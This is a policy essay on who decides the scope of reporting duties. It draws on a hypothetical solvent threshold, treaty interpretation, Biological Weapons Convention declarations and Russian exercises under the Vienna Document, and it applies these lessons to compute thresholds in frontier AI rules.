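# Who decides what must be reported: self-defined scope in arms control declarations and frontier AI rules

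## How a reporting rule sets its scope and who interprets it

A reporting rule requires a state or company to tell someone else about its activities, such as how many troops will take part in an exercise, what a chemical plant made last year, or how much computation went into an AI model. Such rules are long established in arms control and industrial safety law but recent in AI regulation. Each contains a scope rule, which sets the activities, objects or parties the duty covers. The party that owes the report usually decides first whether its own activity falls within that scope. This is called self-classification, and sometimes no one else reviews the decision.

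A hypothetical rule requires a factory to report to the town's fire service if it stores more than 10 tonnes of solvent at one site. The 10 tonnes are the threshold, and the report is a declaration. One factory has 7 tonnes of acetone in a tank, 4 tonnes of a cleaning fluid that is half acetone and half water, 3 tonnes of acetone in a warehouse across the road, and 1 tonne of used acetone waiting for a contractor. Its manager has to use judgement at five points.

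1. What the term means. The rule contains no definition of "solvent". Acetone is one on any reading; the watery cleaning fluid is arguable.
2. How to count the quantity. If the cleaning fluid is in, it could weigh 4 tonnes, or only the 2 tonnes of acetone in it. The manager also has to choose between the fullest day of the year, the average, and whatever is there when she fills in the form.
3. What counts as one unit. The threshold applies to "one site", and the warehouse has its own gate and its own postal address.
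4. Which exemptions apply. Suppose the rule leaves out waste. The used acetone is waste if the contractor burns it, and perhaps stock if he cleans it and sells it back.
5. Who checks the answer. If the fire service never visits, the manager's answer is final in practice, whatever the law provides.

The factory holds 15 tonnes on the broadest reading and 7 on the narrowest. Leaving out any one item keeps the total above the threshold: it is 11 tonnes without the cleaning fluid, 12 without the warehouse, and 14 without the waste. Leaving out both the cleaning fluid and the warehouse lowers the total to 8 tonnes, so the factory does not have to report, even though every weight is accurate. An inspector who examined each choice separately might find them all reasonable and not notice that together they bring the factory under the threshold.

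### Who has the last word

Rules differ widely in who may settle such questions. Under the loosest arrangement, the manager decides alone, and if she concludes that the rule does not cover her factory, she files nothing. A somewhat stricter one lets her decide but requires her to give reasons, so that the fire service can see that she left out the warehouse and ask why. A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on the owner. For example, any factory with a tank larger than 10 tonnes might count as covered until its owner proves otherwise. Under the strictest arrangement, a regulator or an inspectorate decides, either from its own measurements or by designation, which means ruling that a factory is covered regardless of what the manager declared.

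These arrangements describe formal authority. If a fire service has full power to decide what must be reported but only one inspector for four thousand factories, most managers have about as much freedom as they would under the loosest rule. Much of the freedom that reporting parties have comes not from the law but from knowing things the inspector does not, such as what is in the warehouse.

### False reports, narrow readings and changed activities

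If the fire service receives no declaration from the factory, it cannot tell why. The manager may be lying, either by staying silent when she believes the rule covers her or by writing down 9 tonnes when she knows there are 12. She may hold a narrow reading of the rule that she would defend in court, such as the one that gives a total of 8 tonnes. Or she may have switched to smaller, more frequent deliveries, so that all the factory's buildings together never hold more than 9 tonnes, however the amount is counted. In that case the duty does not apply, and the town faces a smaller potential fire. If she had instead moved half the acetone to a shed at the other end of the street, the duty might also no longer apply, but the town would still contain the same amount of acetone.

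*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how statutes should define advanced AI, describes a dispute over a narrow reading of an American energy law. The federal statute provides for efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition of the term does not settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that applied the term to motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small". The court found the statute ambiguous on the point, judged the department's reading reasonable and upheld the rule in 2011. The manufacturers lost, though they had said nothing false. They had submitted their reading to a court that could reject it, which a manager who quietly files nothing never does. This is a good argument for the duty to give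 reasons, which looks modest but lets others contest a reading that would otherwise stay private.

### Limits on a party's own reading

A party that classifies itself under a reporting rule does not get to define the rule's terms. For treaties, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, sets the limits. Article 26 requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith. Article 31 requires them to interpret treaties in good faith, giving terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Interpreters must also consider later agreements between the parties about the meaning, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. A special meaning applies only if the parties intended it, so a state cannot introduce its own definition of "solvent" after signing. Article 32 allows interpreters to use the negotiating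 record and the circumstances in which the treaty was concluded to confirm a meaning, or to settle it when the Article 31 method leaves the text obscure or leads to an absurd result.

If two neighbouring states had written the solvent rule into a treaty so that fire crews on both sides of the border knew what they might face, these articles would narrow the manager's options. Leaving out the waste would probably be safe, since the text exempts it. Leaving out a warehouse twenty metres from the tank would be harder to defend, because it roughly fits the words "one site" but does not serve the rule's purpose well. The two states could still agree that warehouses across a road do not count. Lawyers call such a joint reading an authentic interpretation, and according to *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law* (2016), it has the same legal value as the provision it interprets. One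 state cannot give its own reading that effect by acting alone.

The Vienna Convention does not provide a judge for every dispute. *Grounds for the Application of International Rules of Interpretation in National Courts* (2016) observes that international law has always relied on "auto-appreciation", each state's own assessment of the facts and of what the law requires. If a treaty provides for neither a court nor an inspectorate, a state's legally incorrect interpretation may stand for decades.

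Companies usually have less freedom to interpret the rules. Courts read statutes by similar methods, looking at text, context and purpose, and a company that misreads one can be penalized. The division of authority between courts and agencies has changed, though neither the old approach nor the new one gives the manufacturer the final say. When the court ruled on the motors, American judges had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of certain ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright* in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a court facing the same dispute today might compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the statute.

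Some clauses leave the judgement to the party. *If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese, 2009) defines self-judging clauses as treaty provisions by which a state keeps the right to escape an obligation on the basis of its own subjective assessment. They usually contain a phrase such as "if the state considers" or "in the state's opinion". *Self-Judging Clauses in International Dispute Settlement* (Schill, 2011) compares two clauses of a convention between Djibouti and France. Under one, a state may refuse help in a criminal case if the offence is not punishable in both countries, which anyone can check in the two criminal codes. Under the other, it may refuse if it "considers" that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, and outsiders cannot look up what a state considers.

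Courts presume that a party may not decide for itself how a rule applies unless the text says so. Eichberger (2024), in *Self-judgment in international law*, traces this presumption to *Nicaragua v. United States*, in which the International Court of Justice interpreted a 1956 treaty with an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court contrasted this wording with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which excepts action that a party "considers necessary", and concluded that the 1956 treaty did not leave necessity to the party alone. Argentina later claimed a similar freedom for its emergency measures in the financial crisis of 2001–2002, but failed because its treaty also lacked wording like "considers". Likewise, a duty to declare "more than 10 tonnes of solvent" does not let a party decide for itself what counts as solvent, whereas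 a duty to declare "more than 10 tonnes of what the operator considers solvent" leaves that decision to the operator.

Even the express wording gives states less discretion than they have hoped for. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on France's refusal to send Djibouti a case file. France claimed exclusive discretion under the "considers" clause. The Court granted it very considerable discretion but kept the power to review whether France had used it in good faith, and found that France had done so. Panels of the World Trade Organization have since required a state that invokes the trade agreements' security exception to explain how its measure relates, at least plausibly, to the security interest it names. Saudi Arabia partly failed that test because a panel saw no link between its break in relations with Qatar and its refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated a Qatari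 company's programmes. The ruling never became binding because Saudi Arabia appealed to a body that had stopped functioning.

A few governments have responded with stronger drafting. Under a footnote in the 2006 trade agreement between Peru and the United States, arbitrators "shall find that the exception applies" once a party invokes it. The party therefore decides alone, in law as well as in practice, but the drafters had to say so explicitly. The most relevant clause of this kind for reporting rules is Article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which allows a party to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

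### Why drafters leave terms open

Negotiators often leave a term undefined because they could not otherwise agree on a rule at all. If they cannot agree whether diluted acetone is a solvent, they can still agree on a treaty that uses the word "solvent". Schill and Briese describe self-judging clauses in similar terms, as an exit valve that makes states willing to enter a cooperative regime. They also warn that a state may later use its discretion well beyond what its partners had expected.

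States may also prefer loose wording because a definition exact enough for outsiders to check can reveal sensitive information. A precise list of the equipment that makes a laboratory militarily interesting also shows others what to acquire, and exact answers about a sensitive site help anyone who wants to attack it. The declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are an example of looser wording, since they leave some terms for the declaring state to interpret.

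Advances in technology can also make a definition outdated. American export controls in the 1990s and early 2000s defined a "supercomputer" by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the figure, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped meaning much, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best". One remedy is for the statute to use a broad term and for an agency to define it in detail, because an agency can usually amend its rules faster than a legislature can amend a law. Even so, the ordinary American procedure for changing such a rule takes from several months to several years.

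Vague reporting rules harm several parties. Cautious companies report or restrict more than the law requires, others unintentionally report too little and risk punishment, and the public pays for the litigation and is less well protected. Readers also can't compare declarations made under a vague rule. Of two factories with identical stocks, one may report 15 tonnes and the other nothing. The franker one then looks more hazardous, so managers who notice this have a reason to read the rule more narrowly the next year.

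### What training an AI model involves

AI laws raise the same questions, but the things they cover are less familiar. Several set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model, so it matters which stages of training count.

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units that developers arrange in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as the process in which an algorithm adjusts those weights when the model makes mistakes. For a language model, most of the early work is pre-training. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, the algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats over trillions of fragments. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is rather poor at responding to users,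 and may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. These later stages are usually called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier improvements came largely from using bigger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use.

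Some training material now comes from other models. Synthetic data is text, code or other material that a model generates and a developer uses for training. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, so that it gains part of the larger model's ability at a much lower cost.

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations, and is often confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*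 relays the estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

Somebody has to decide which operations count toward a model's computation total, even though the arithmetic itself is less open to argument than the word "solvent". A small model trained by distillation may have needed little computation of its own, while the large model used a great deal to produce the training examples. Deciding whether to add that computation to the small model's total is much like deciding whether to weigh the water in the cleaning fluid.

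## Terms left to the reporting state: declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It has no inspectorate. Instead, member states exchange annual declarations about laboratories, vaccine plants and defence research, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs). The forms leave several important terms undefined.

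The Convention's ban depends on purpose. Bijl, Cürük and Ding quote its definition in *The INTENT Framework*, a proposal for rating the risk of biological facilities. The definition covers germs and toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as well as delivery devices and other equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". A state can therefore lawfully keep anthrax bacteria for vaccine research but not for weapons.

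Britain, which wrote the early drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention, doubted from the start that anyone could fully verify compliance with it. Filippa Lentzos's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2019) gives the reasons. The same equipment and skills serve both medicine and weapons. Organisms also reproduce, so inspectors cannot check stocks against records as they do under the chemical weapons treaty.

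### The forms

Member states agreed on the confidence-building measures in 1986 at the Second Review Conference, one of the meetings they hold about every five years to review the treaty. Experts worked out the details in 1987. In 1991 the Third Review Conference added declarations on defence programmes, past weapons programmes, legislation and vaccine plants. In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, and amended three other forms. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) contains the resulting forms, which states complete by 15 April each year for the previous calendar year.

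| Form | Subject | What brings something within scope |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories | Maximum containment, as international laboratory manuals specify it |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence research and development | A national "programme"; for individual sites, a "substantial proportion" of resources |
| B | Disease outbreaks | An outbreak that seems to deviate from "the normal pattern" |
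| C | Publication of research | Research "directly related to the Convention" |
| E | Legislation | Laws, regulations or other measures that implement the ban or govern biosafety and trade in pathogens |
| F | Past programmes | Offensive or defensive programmes since 1 January 1946 |
| G | Vaccine plants | Production of vaccines that the state licenses for human use |

The 1986 conference called the CBMs "politically binding", and members still disagree about what that means. The UN guide treats participation as a requirement, because the conference decided by consensus that states "are to implement" the measures. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, for *BWC confidence-building measures* (2025). They found substantial support both for that view and for the view that participation is voluntary. A state that files nothing faces no penalty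 in either case.

The forms differ considerably in how much they leave the state to decide. Part 1 of Form A uses the criteria for maximum containment (biosafety level 4) in the World Health Organization's laboratory manual and similar guidelines, so two governments should agree on whether a laboratory qualifies. Form B gives much less guidance, and in 2011 the parties acknowledged in a new sentence on the form that no universal standards exist for what deviates from the normal pattern.

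### Filling in the biodefence declaration

Part 2 of Form A covers biological defence programmes, which are the most likely to raise suspicion between states because defensive work is the closest to work on the weapons themselves. A state first answers yes or no to whether it has any national programmes of biological defence research and development on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. If it answers no, it has nothing more to declare in Part 2.

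Officials have to decide what counts as a programme before they answer, because the form does not define the term. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs defines a defensive programme only in its advice on Form F, as all activities and studies that a state finances to develop protection against biological weapons. That advice has no formal status. Scattered grants from several ministries would count under this broad definition, but a government could instead decide that a programme must have a name, a budget line and a director, and leave the grants out.

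They also have to decide which work is defence. The form lists nine areas: prophylaxis, pathogenicity and virulence, diagnostics, aerobiology (the study of airborne organisms), detection, treatment, toxinology, physical protection and decontamination, and it adds "other related research". Most of these areas are also part of ordinary medicine. A faster test for plague could serve ordinary patient care or defence, so the officials must ask what it is for. The list does not mention threat assessment, in which researchers reproduce an attacker's methods to learn how dangerous they would be. A state could report such work as "other related research" or leave it off the form.

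How a state defines biological defence can change its declaration a great deal. In a German return for 2011 in the UN guide, the defence ministry reported about €9.13 million. The health ministry added about €5.9 million for a biological security centre at the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, and the interior ministry added about €5,200 for two workshops. If Germany had counted only its defence ministry's programme as biological defence, the return would have left out roughly two-fifths of the money.

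The state must then complete a separate form for each facility that devotes a "substantial proportion" of its resources to a programme. The form sets no percentage and does not specify whether to measure resources in money, staff or floor space. A small laboratory with 30 of its 40 scientists (75 per cent) working on biodefence would clearly need a form. A large institute with 80 of its 1,000 scientists (8 per cent) on biodefence might not need one, although it has more than twice as many biodefence scientists.

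The questions become exact only at this point. They cover laboratory floor area in square metres at each containment level, numbers of scientists and technicians, and funding for research, development and testing. A state can answer all of them accurately for the facilities it has listed and still omit the facility its neighbours most want to know about.

### Missing, incomplete and differently read returns

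Missing returns are the easiest failing to measure. Iris Hunger and Nicolas Isla counted the returns from 1987 to 2005 for UNIDIR's *Toward a Stronger BTWC* (2006). The number rose from 19 in the first year to a peak of 53 in 1996 and stood at 50 in 2005. In most years, under a third of members took part. Only eight states filed every year, and more than 40 per cent had never filed. Shearer and colleagues report that participation has since risen, first passing half of the membership in 2021 and reaching 104 returns in 2023.

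A missing return is weak evidence of concealment. The interviewees described small delegations where the same few officials handle reports for several treaties, and said a first CBM return takes far more work than later ones. Irregular filing also leaves readers unable to tell from the CBMs whether old information is still accurate. By 2005, for example, India had filed only once, in 1997.

Other states submit incomplete declarations. Hunger and Isla found that Spain had given no funding figures for its biodefence facilities and that Italy had listed vaccine plants without the diseases their vaccines covered. Readers can see those gaps, but no reader could have seen the one in the United Kingdom's 1992 declaration on past programmes. The declaration omitted wartime experiments with livestock diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest. The omission came to light only because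 the government corrected the declaration in 2012, after a review of files in the National Archives.

The third problem arises when states answer in full but interpret the question differently. On the biodefence form, states report total staff and, separately, contractors. Some states included contractors in the total and others did not, so the figures are not comparable. Loose wording can also lead states to report too much. Form A at that time covered laboratories that "specialize in permitted biological activities directly related to the Convention". States declared a very large number of sites, most of which had neither maximum containment nor defence funding.

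Differences over the word "programme" are harder to detect. Between 1992 and 2003, the number of biodefence programmes that states declared in a year rose from 12 to 21. Hunger and Isla see a trend towards new programmes, and ten states declared starting one. But some of the rise might come from governments that began to call existing work a programme, and a reader of the returns cannot distinguish new programmes from relabelled ones.

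Nobody has measured how often returns are wrong, and Hunger and Isla knew of almost no analyses of whether they are complete. In interviews that Shearer and colleagues conducted in 2023 and early 2024, many interviewees worried about inaccurate or omitted information. They attributed some of it to deliberate concealment and some to honest differences, including over what qualifies as biodefence. The researchers expressly did not judge whether these perceptions were correct. The CBMs include no formal process for asking a state which explanation applies. Outsiders can do little to check the returns, since only 31 of the 104 for 2023 were public.

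### The American projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* described three secret American projects. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency used off-the-shelf materials to build a plant that could produce harmless stand-ins for anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to engineer its own copy of a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain that Russian scientists had developed. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a bomblet, a small munition for scattering germs, based on a Soviet design.

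In *Defending Against Biodefence* (2003), Barbara Hatch Rosenberg wrote that none of this work had appeared in the annual American returns. She chaired the biological weapons working group of the Federation of American Scientists and was campaigning for limits on biodefence. She inferred that officials had "conveniently assumed" they had to declare only the Defense Department's official biodefence programme, although intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy had taken on similar work. A code of conduct that her group and others drafted in 2002 would have ruled out that assumption by defining a biodefence programme as all government and private activities related to defence against biological weapons, whatever the name of the programme or the agency.

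According to Rosenberg, CIA lawyers concluded that Clear Vision complied with the Convention, and American officials said the bomblets had no fuses and so were not functional weapons. Rosenberg replied that the Convention allows germs, but not means of delivery, for protective purposes. In her view, "designed to use" refers to what a device is suited for, whatever its builder intends. She also quoted the head of the Army's infectious disease institute, who told the Senate in 1989 that work on weapons delivery systems was clearly prohibited.

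The bomblet could be lawful and still belong in a declaration, and the government's argument that it was lawful makes leaving it out harder to defend. If the CIA built the bomblet to learn how to protect people from one, the work was research for biological defence, which the form asks about. The government could have replied that a single intelligence project is not a "programme", or that threat assessment is not on the form's list. Both replies are possible because the form leaves states to interpret those terms. But neither fits well with a question about "any" national programmes anywhere under the state's control, or with a list that includes aerobiology and "other related research".

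A more practical reason for the omission is secrecy, since a detailed entry might have shown adversaries where American defences were weak. Rosenberg answered that a state can declare a project's existence but withhold results that bear on national security. She noted that the Pentagon itself said after the newspaper's disclosures that no critical information had been lost. The critics' reading of the wording is stronger, but the CBMs gave no one the authority to settle the dispute.

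### The case for open terms, and the protocol that failed

The best argument for leaving terms open comes from the ban itself, which defines weapons by their purpose. Bijl and colleagues point out that this definition already covers gene editing and pathogens designed with AI, neither of which the drafters could have foreseen in 1972. A fixed list of forbidden germs would have needed constant revision, and a weapons designer could have used it to find germs that were still allowed.

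Part 1 of Form A, which covers maximum-containment laboratories, has the most exact test in the scheme, so it is easy to see how to stay outside it. Some experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed stressed that much high-consequence research does not need maximum containment. A state that does such work one containment level down does not have to describe that laboratory in part 1. If it has no maximum-containment laboratory, it only has to tick a box for the highest level it does have.

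This argument is weaker for declarations than for the ban. A gap in a list of banned weapons would make some weapons legal, but a gap in a list of things to declare would only deprive other states of a report, since the weapon would still be banned. The Convention could therefore keep its open definition of a weapon and still have fixed rules about what to declare. Every member could see the gaps in those rules and propose to close them, whereas only the United States knew what its reading of "programme" had left out.

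Open definitions also cause disputes. In the 1990s Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. Bijl and colleagues recount that Denmark and the Netherlands said the Convention did not cover insects. According to Lentzos, the formal consultation that followed did not resolve the accusation.

Negotiators tried to write fixed rules for declarations. From 1995 to 2001, an Ad Hoc Group of member states worked on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the Convention that would cover declarations, visits and investigations. Its mandate included defining terms and drawing up lists. The draft protocol included triggers, which are facts that oblige a state to declare. Hunger and Isla name biodefence programmes, large vaccine production capacity and maximum containment as important triggers. The group's drafts also listed germs, toxins and equipment.

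Agreement on the details came slowly. One draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group put the definition of a biological defence programme in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and offered two names for what it defined. Another of the group's drafts gave 1925, 1946 and 1975 as possible start dates for the period in which past programmes had to be declared. Britain ran its offensive programme from 1940 to the late 1950s, so a 1925 start would have covered all of it, a 1946 start only the postwar years, and a 1975 start none of it.

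Richard Lennane, a UN official who was secretary of the 2001 review conference, lists the difficulty of specifying which facilities and activities to monitor among the serious problems in the protocol talks. He also names disputes over trade in sensitive equipment and over inspections that might expose military or commercial secrets. In April 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text. That July the United States rejected both the text and the idea of a protocol, citing among other things "the inherent difficulty of crafting a mechanism" suited to biological weapons.

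The United States objected to more than the drafting. According to Rosenberg, two weeks before the rejection Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told a congressional subcommittee that several agencies were doing biological work that raised "ambiguities" about its purpose. To protect their interests, the agencies had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures. This suggests that at least part of the resistance came from a fear that the new rules would work. The talks failed for several reasons, so they do not prove that usable triggers for biology are impossible to write, but they do indicate that a state with secret projects may prefer the vaguer form.

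### Where the talks stand

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics, which include confidence-building and transparency, and compliance and verification. The group held its sixth session in August 2025. NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* reports that by then many in the field agreed that the present confidence-building measures were necessary but insufficient, but disagreed about whether traditional verification was practical or feasible. The group's proposals are meant for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

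Several proposals would change what states must declare. Some experts in the study by Shearer and colleagues wanted states to describe their research programmes, including work at lower containment levels, instead of detailing high-containment floor space. Russia proposed in 2022 that states also declare military biological activities outside their own territory. States must already report on the biodefence form any programmes under their jurisdiction or control, wherever they are, so the proposal partly restates an existing duty. Several interviewees thought the proposal was politically motivated and feared it would cast suspicion on legitimate cooperation with poorer countries. Others warned that making the forms more work could lead fewer states to fill them in.

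## Splitting and relabelling forces to stay below a threshold

Europe's main reporting rule for military exercises has exact figures, which the biological declarations lack. The *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) commits the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, Belarus and every NATO member, to tell one another about their land forces and larger exercises. Like the biological declarations, it is politically but not legally binding. The meaning of 13,000 troops is clear, but governments have argued for years about which troops to add together.

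### What the Vienna Document counts

A state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise that involves 9,000 or more troops at any time, including support troops. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) lists the equipment limits that trigger the same duty: 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 mm calibre. The state must also invite observers if the exercise reaches 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, or the same limits as above for the other equipment. For amphibious, helicopter and parachute landings, the troop limit for observers is 3,500. Reaching any one of these figures is enough, so an exercise with 8,000 troops and 310 tanks requires observers.

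The general limits apply to land forces that take part "in the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command", with or without air and naval forces. The document does not define "single operational command", even though whether forces are counted together depends on it.

Suppose a state holds three exercises in the same week, each with 6,000 troops at a different training ground, and all following one war scenario. If one commander runs all three, they count as one exercise of 18,000 troops, and the state must give notice and invite observers. If each has its own commander, they count as three exercises of 6,000, and the state has to do neither, even though the troops' activities are the same. If two share a commander, those two count as one exercise of 12,000, which requires notice but not observers. An AI developer might similarly divide its work between several models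 or firms.

Timing matters too, because the document counts the troops involved at any one time. If the state holds its three exercises in successive weeks with different soldiers, no more than 6,000 are in the field together. The state then stays below both thresholds even if it admits that one commander is in charge throughout.

The document also allows "snap" exercises, which commanders call without warning their own troops. A readiness test would be of little use if soldiers had six weeks to prepare, so the state gives notice only when the exercise begins. It has to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. Litzenberger (2017), who had just served as deputy US representative to NATO, argues in *Beyond Zapad 2017* that Russia routinely abuses this allowance. His main example is a snap exercise of 150,000 troops in February 2014 that helped mask the occupation of Crimea.

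### Zapad-2017

Russia and Belarus hold a joint exercise called Zapad ("West") roughly every four years. For September 2017 they announced about 12,700 troops, 300 short of the 13,000 that requires observers. The government website Belarus.by (2017) published the Russian Defence Ministry's breakdown, which listed more than 7,200 Belarusians and about 5,500 Russians. About 3,000 of the Russians would go to Belarus, bringing the total there to about 10,200, and the other 2,500 would train in Russia. Belarus gave the 12,700 figure in its formal notice to the OSCE, according to Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* (2017).

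Other governments expected far more Russian troops. Poland's general staff estimated about 100,000, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000. Igor Sutyagin, a specialist on the Russian military, collected these figures in *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, and himself estimated 65,000 to 70,000. He showed his working, so readers can see which parts are well supported.

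He began with the 110 tanks, 200 armoured combat vehicles and 50 artillery pieces that Russia had reported for the part of the exercise on its own soil. This roughly matched the equipment of a tank regiment, a motor rifle regiment and a reconnaissance battalion, which together have about 4,700 soldiers, but Russia had announced only 2,500. If the units came at full strength, adding their 4,700 soldiers to the 10,200 in Belarus gives 14,900, already enough to require observers.

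Sutyagin next drew on the Russian ministry's request for 4,162 railway wagons for transport to Belarus, compared with 125 in 2015 and 50 in 2016. He inferred that a whole tank division of about 9,600 troops was on its way, with 1,500 to 5,000 others. This inference is the weakest part of his estimate. Russia replied that the wagons were for joint exercises throughout 2017, according to OSW (2017), a Polish research centre. A later NATO account accepts a total of 60,000 to 70,000 troops but puts only about 12,000 in Belarus, so the extra division probably never came.

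The remaining 41,000 or so, about three-fifths of the total, were in Russia and were not secret. Sutyagin estimated their number from public statements in a second commentary for RUSI. The commander of the airborne forces said that his headquarters and three divisions would take part. The Baltic Fleet's commander said the same of all the fleet's land, air and sea forces, and the Belarusian defence minister described an exercise stretching from Belarus to the Kola Peninsula, in the Arctic. Sutyagin added up the units these remarks seemed to cover: 19,000 to 20,000 airborne troops, 11,700 from the Baltic Fleet and 9,800 from the Northern Fleet. He may have counted soldiers who stayed in barracks, but most of the gap between 12,700 and 65,000 depended on which activities were considered part of Zapad.

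Russia maintained that the other activities did not. Its ambassador to NATO, Aleksander Grushko, dismissed talk of 100,000 troops being split into groups below the threshold. In *NATO skeptical of Russian Zapad exercise*, Schultz (2017) quotes him as saying that observers would come if the exercises met the threshold, and "If not, not." Deputy defence minister Alexander Fomin said that troop and equipment numbers were both below the levels for mandatory observation, and that Russia was inviting foreign representatives on its own initiative. Litzenberger regards such one-day visits for guests as window dressing, because the Vienna Document entitles observers to briefings, conversations with soldiers and flights over the area for as long as the exercise stays above the threshold.

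After the exercise, the commander of the Russian army, General Salyukov, told the news agency TASS that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise" and that it had taken place on many ranges. His remark undercuts the claim that the rest was separate. Even so, RUSI's *Formations and Units involved in ‘Zapad-2017’ Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises* (2017) referred only to a "possible" violation, and Litzenberger thought the true number might never be known.

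### The later figures for Kavkaz-2016

A year before Zapad, Russia held Kavkaz-2016 ("Caucasus") in its Southern Military District. As the exercise opened, the Defence Ministry announced that about 12,500 troops would take part, according to UNIAN's *Russia begins strategic exercise in Southern Military District* (2016). Sutyagin writes that Russia afterwards admitted to 222,000, while Litzenberger and NATO give 120,000.

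The lower figure comes from Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, who spoke to reporters on 9 September 2016, during the exercise. According to TASS (2016), he said that more than 120,000 people had taken part "consecutively, at different periods" in three military districts. They included federal ministry staff and central bank specialists. He said that no more than 12,500 troops had been involved at any one time in the Southern district, "which does not contradict the Vienna Document". TASS's *Russia's Kavkaz-2016 drills were not aimed against Ukraine* (2016) reported the same figures five days later, and neither report mentions 222,000.

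Gerasimov was therefore explaining how he had counted the 12,500, not admitting that the figure had been false. He had counted troops in one district at one moment. Counting at one moment is consistent with the document, which counts the troops involved at any one time. Counting only one district has much less support in the text, which doesn't mention military districts. Gerasimov did not give the peak for all three districts combined within the area the document covers, which was the relevant figure if one command ran the exercise across them.

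### Zapad-2021 and the readiness check of 2022

In *On the “Zapad-2021” joint strategic exercise*, Gavrilov (2021), who headed the Russian delegation, told the other OSCE states that up to 200,000 personnel would take part in Russia and Belarus. Gavrilov added that the number covered by the Vienna Document would not exceed 6,400 on Russian territory.

The United States Mission to the OSCE replied the same day in its *AOB Statement on Russian ZAPAD-21* (2021). It asked how Russia interpreted "single operational command" and why the whole of Zapad did not count as one engagement of land forces in the same exercise activity. It also pointed out that states must announce any exercise of more than 40,000 troops about two years ahead. If Zapad was one exercise of 200,000 troops, Russia had missed the November 2019 deadline.

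Russia answered in October in the Delegation of the Russian Federation's *On the outcome of the "Zapad-2021" exercise in September 2021* (2021). The delegation claimed full compliance but did not define a single command. It said that observers were unnecessary because Russian and foreign troops in the Russian phase had together numbered no more than 9,000. It also described one exercise with a single scenario, directed by the two countries' chiefs of staff. Russia could have argued that directing an exercise differs from commanding the forces in it, but the delegation did not do so in the briefing.

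Russia and Belarus also changed how they counted. In 2017, their figure of 12,700 covered the troops in both countries. For 2021, according to Rochan Consulting's *Zapad-2021 Strategic-Operational exercise* (2021), the Belarusian chief of staff gave 12,800 for Belarus alone. Adding Russia's 6,400 gives 19,200. Both figures are maximums and the peaks might have fallen on different days, but even by the organizers' own numbers, a combined count would probably have required observers.

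The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* reports Gerasimov as saying that 20,000 troops exercised at a single training area, Mulino, on 13 September. If at least 13,000 of them were land forces under one commander, Russia could not have stayed below the threshold by splitting the exercise, and its case would fail on this figure alone.

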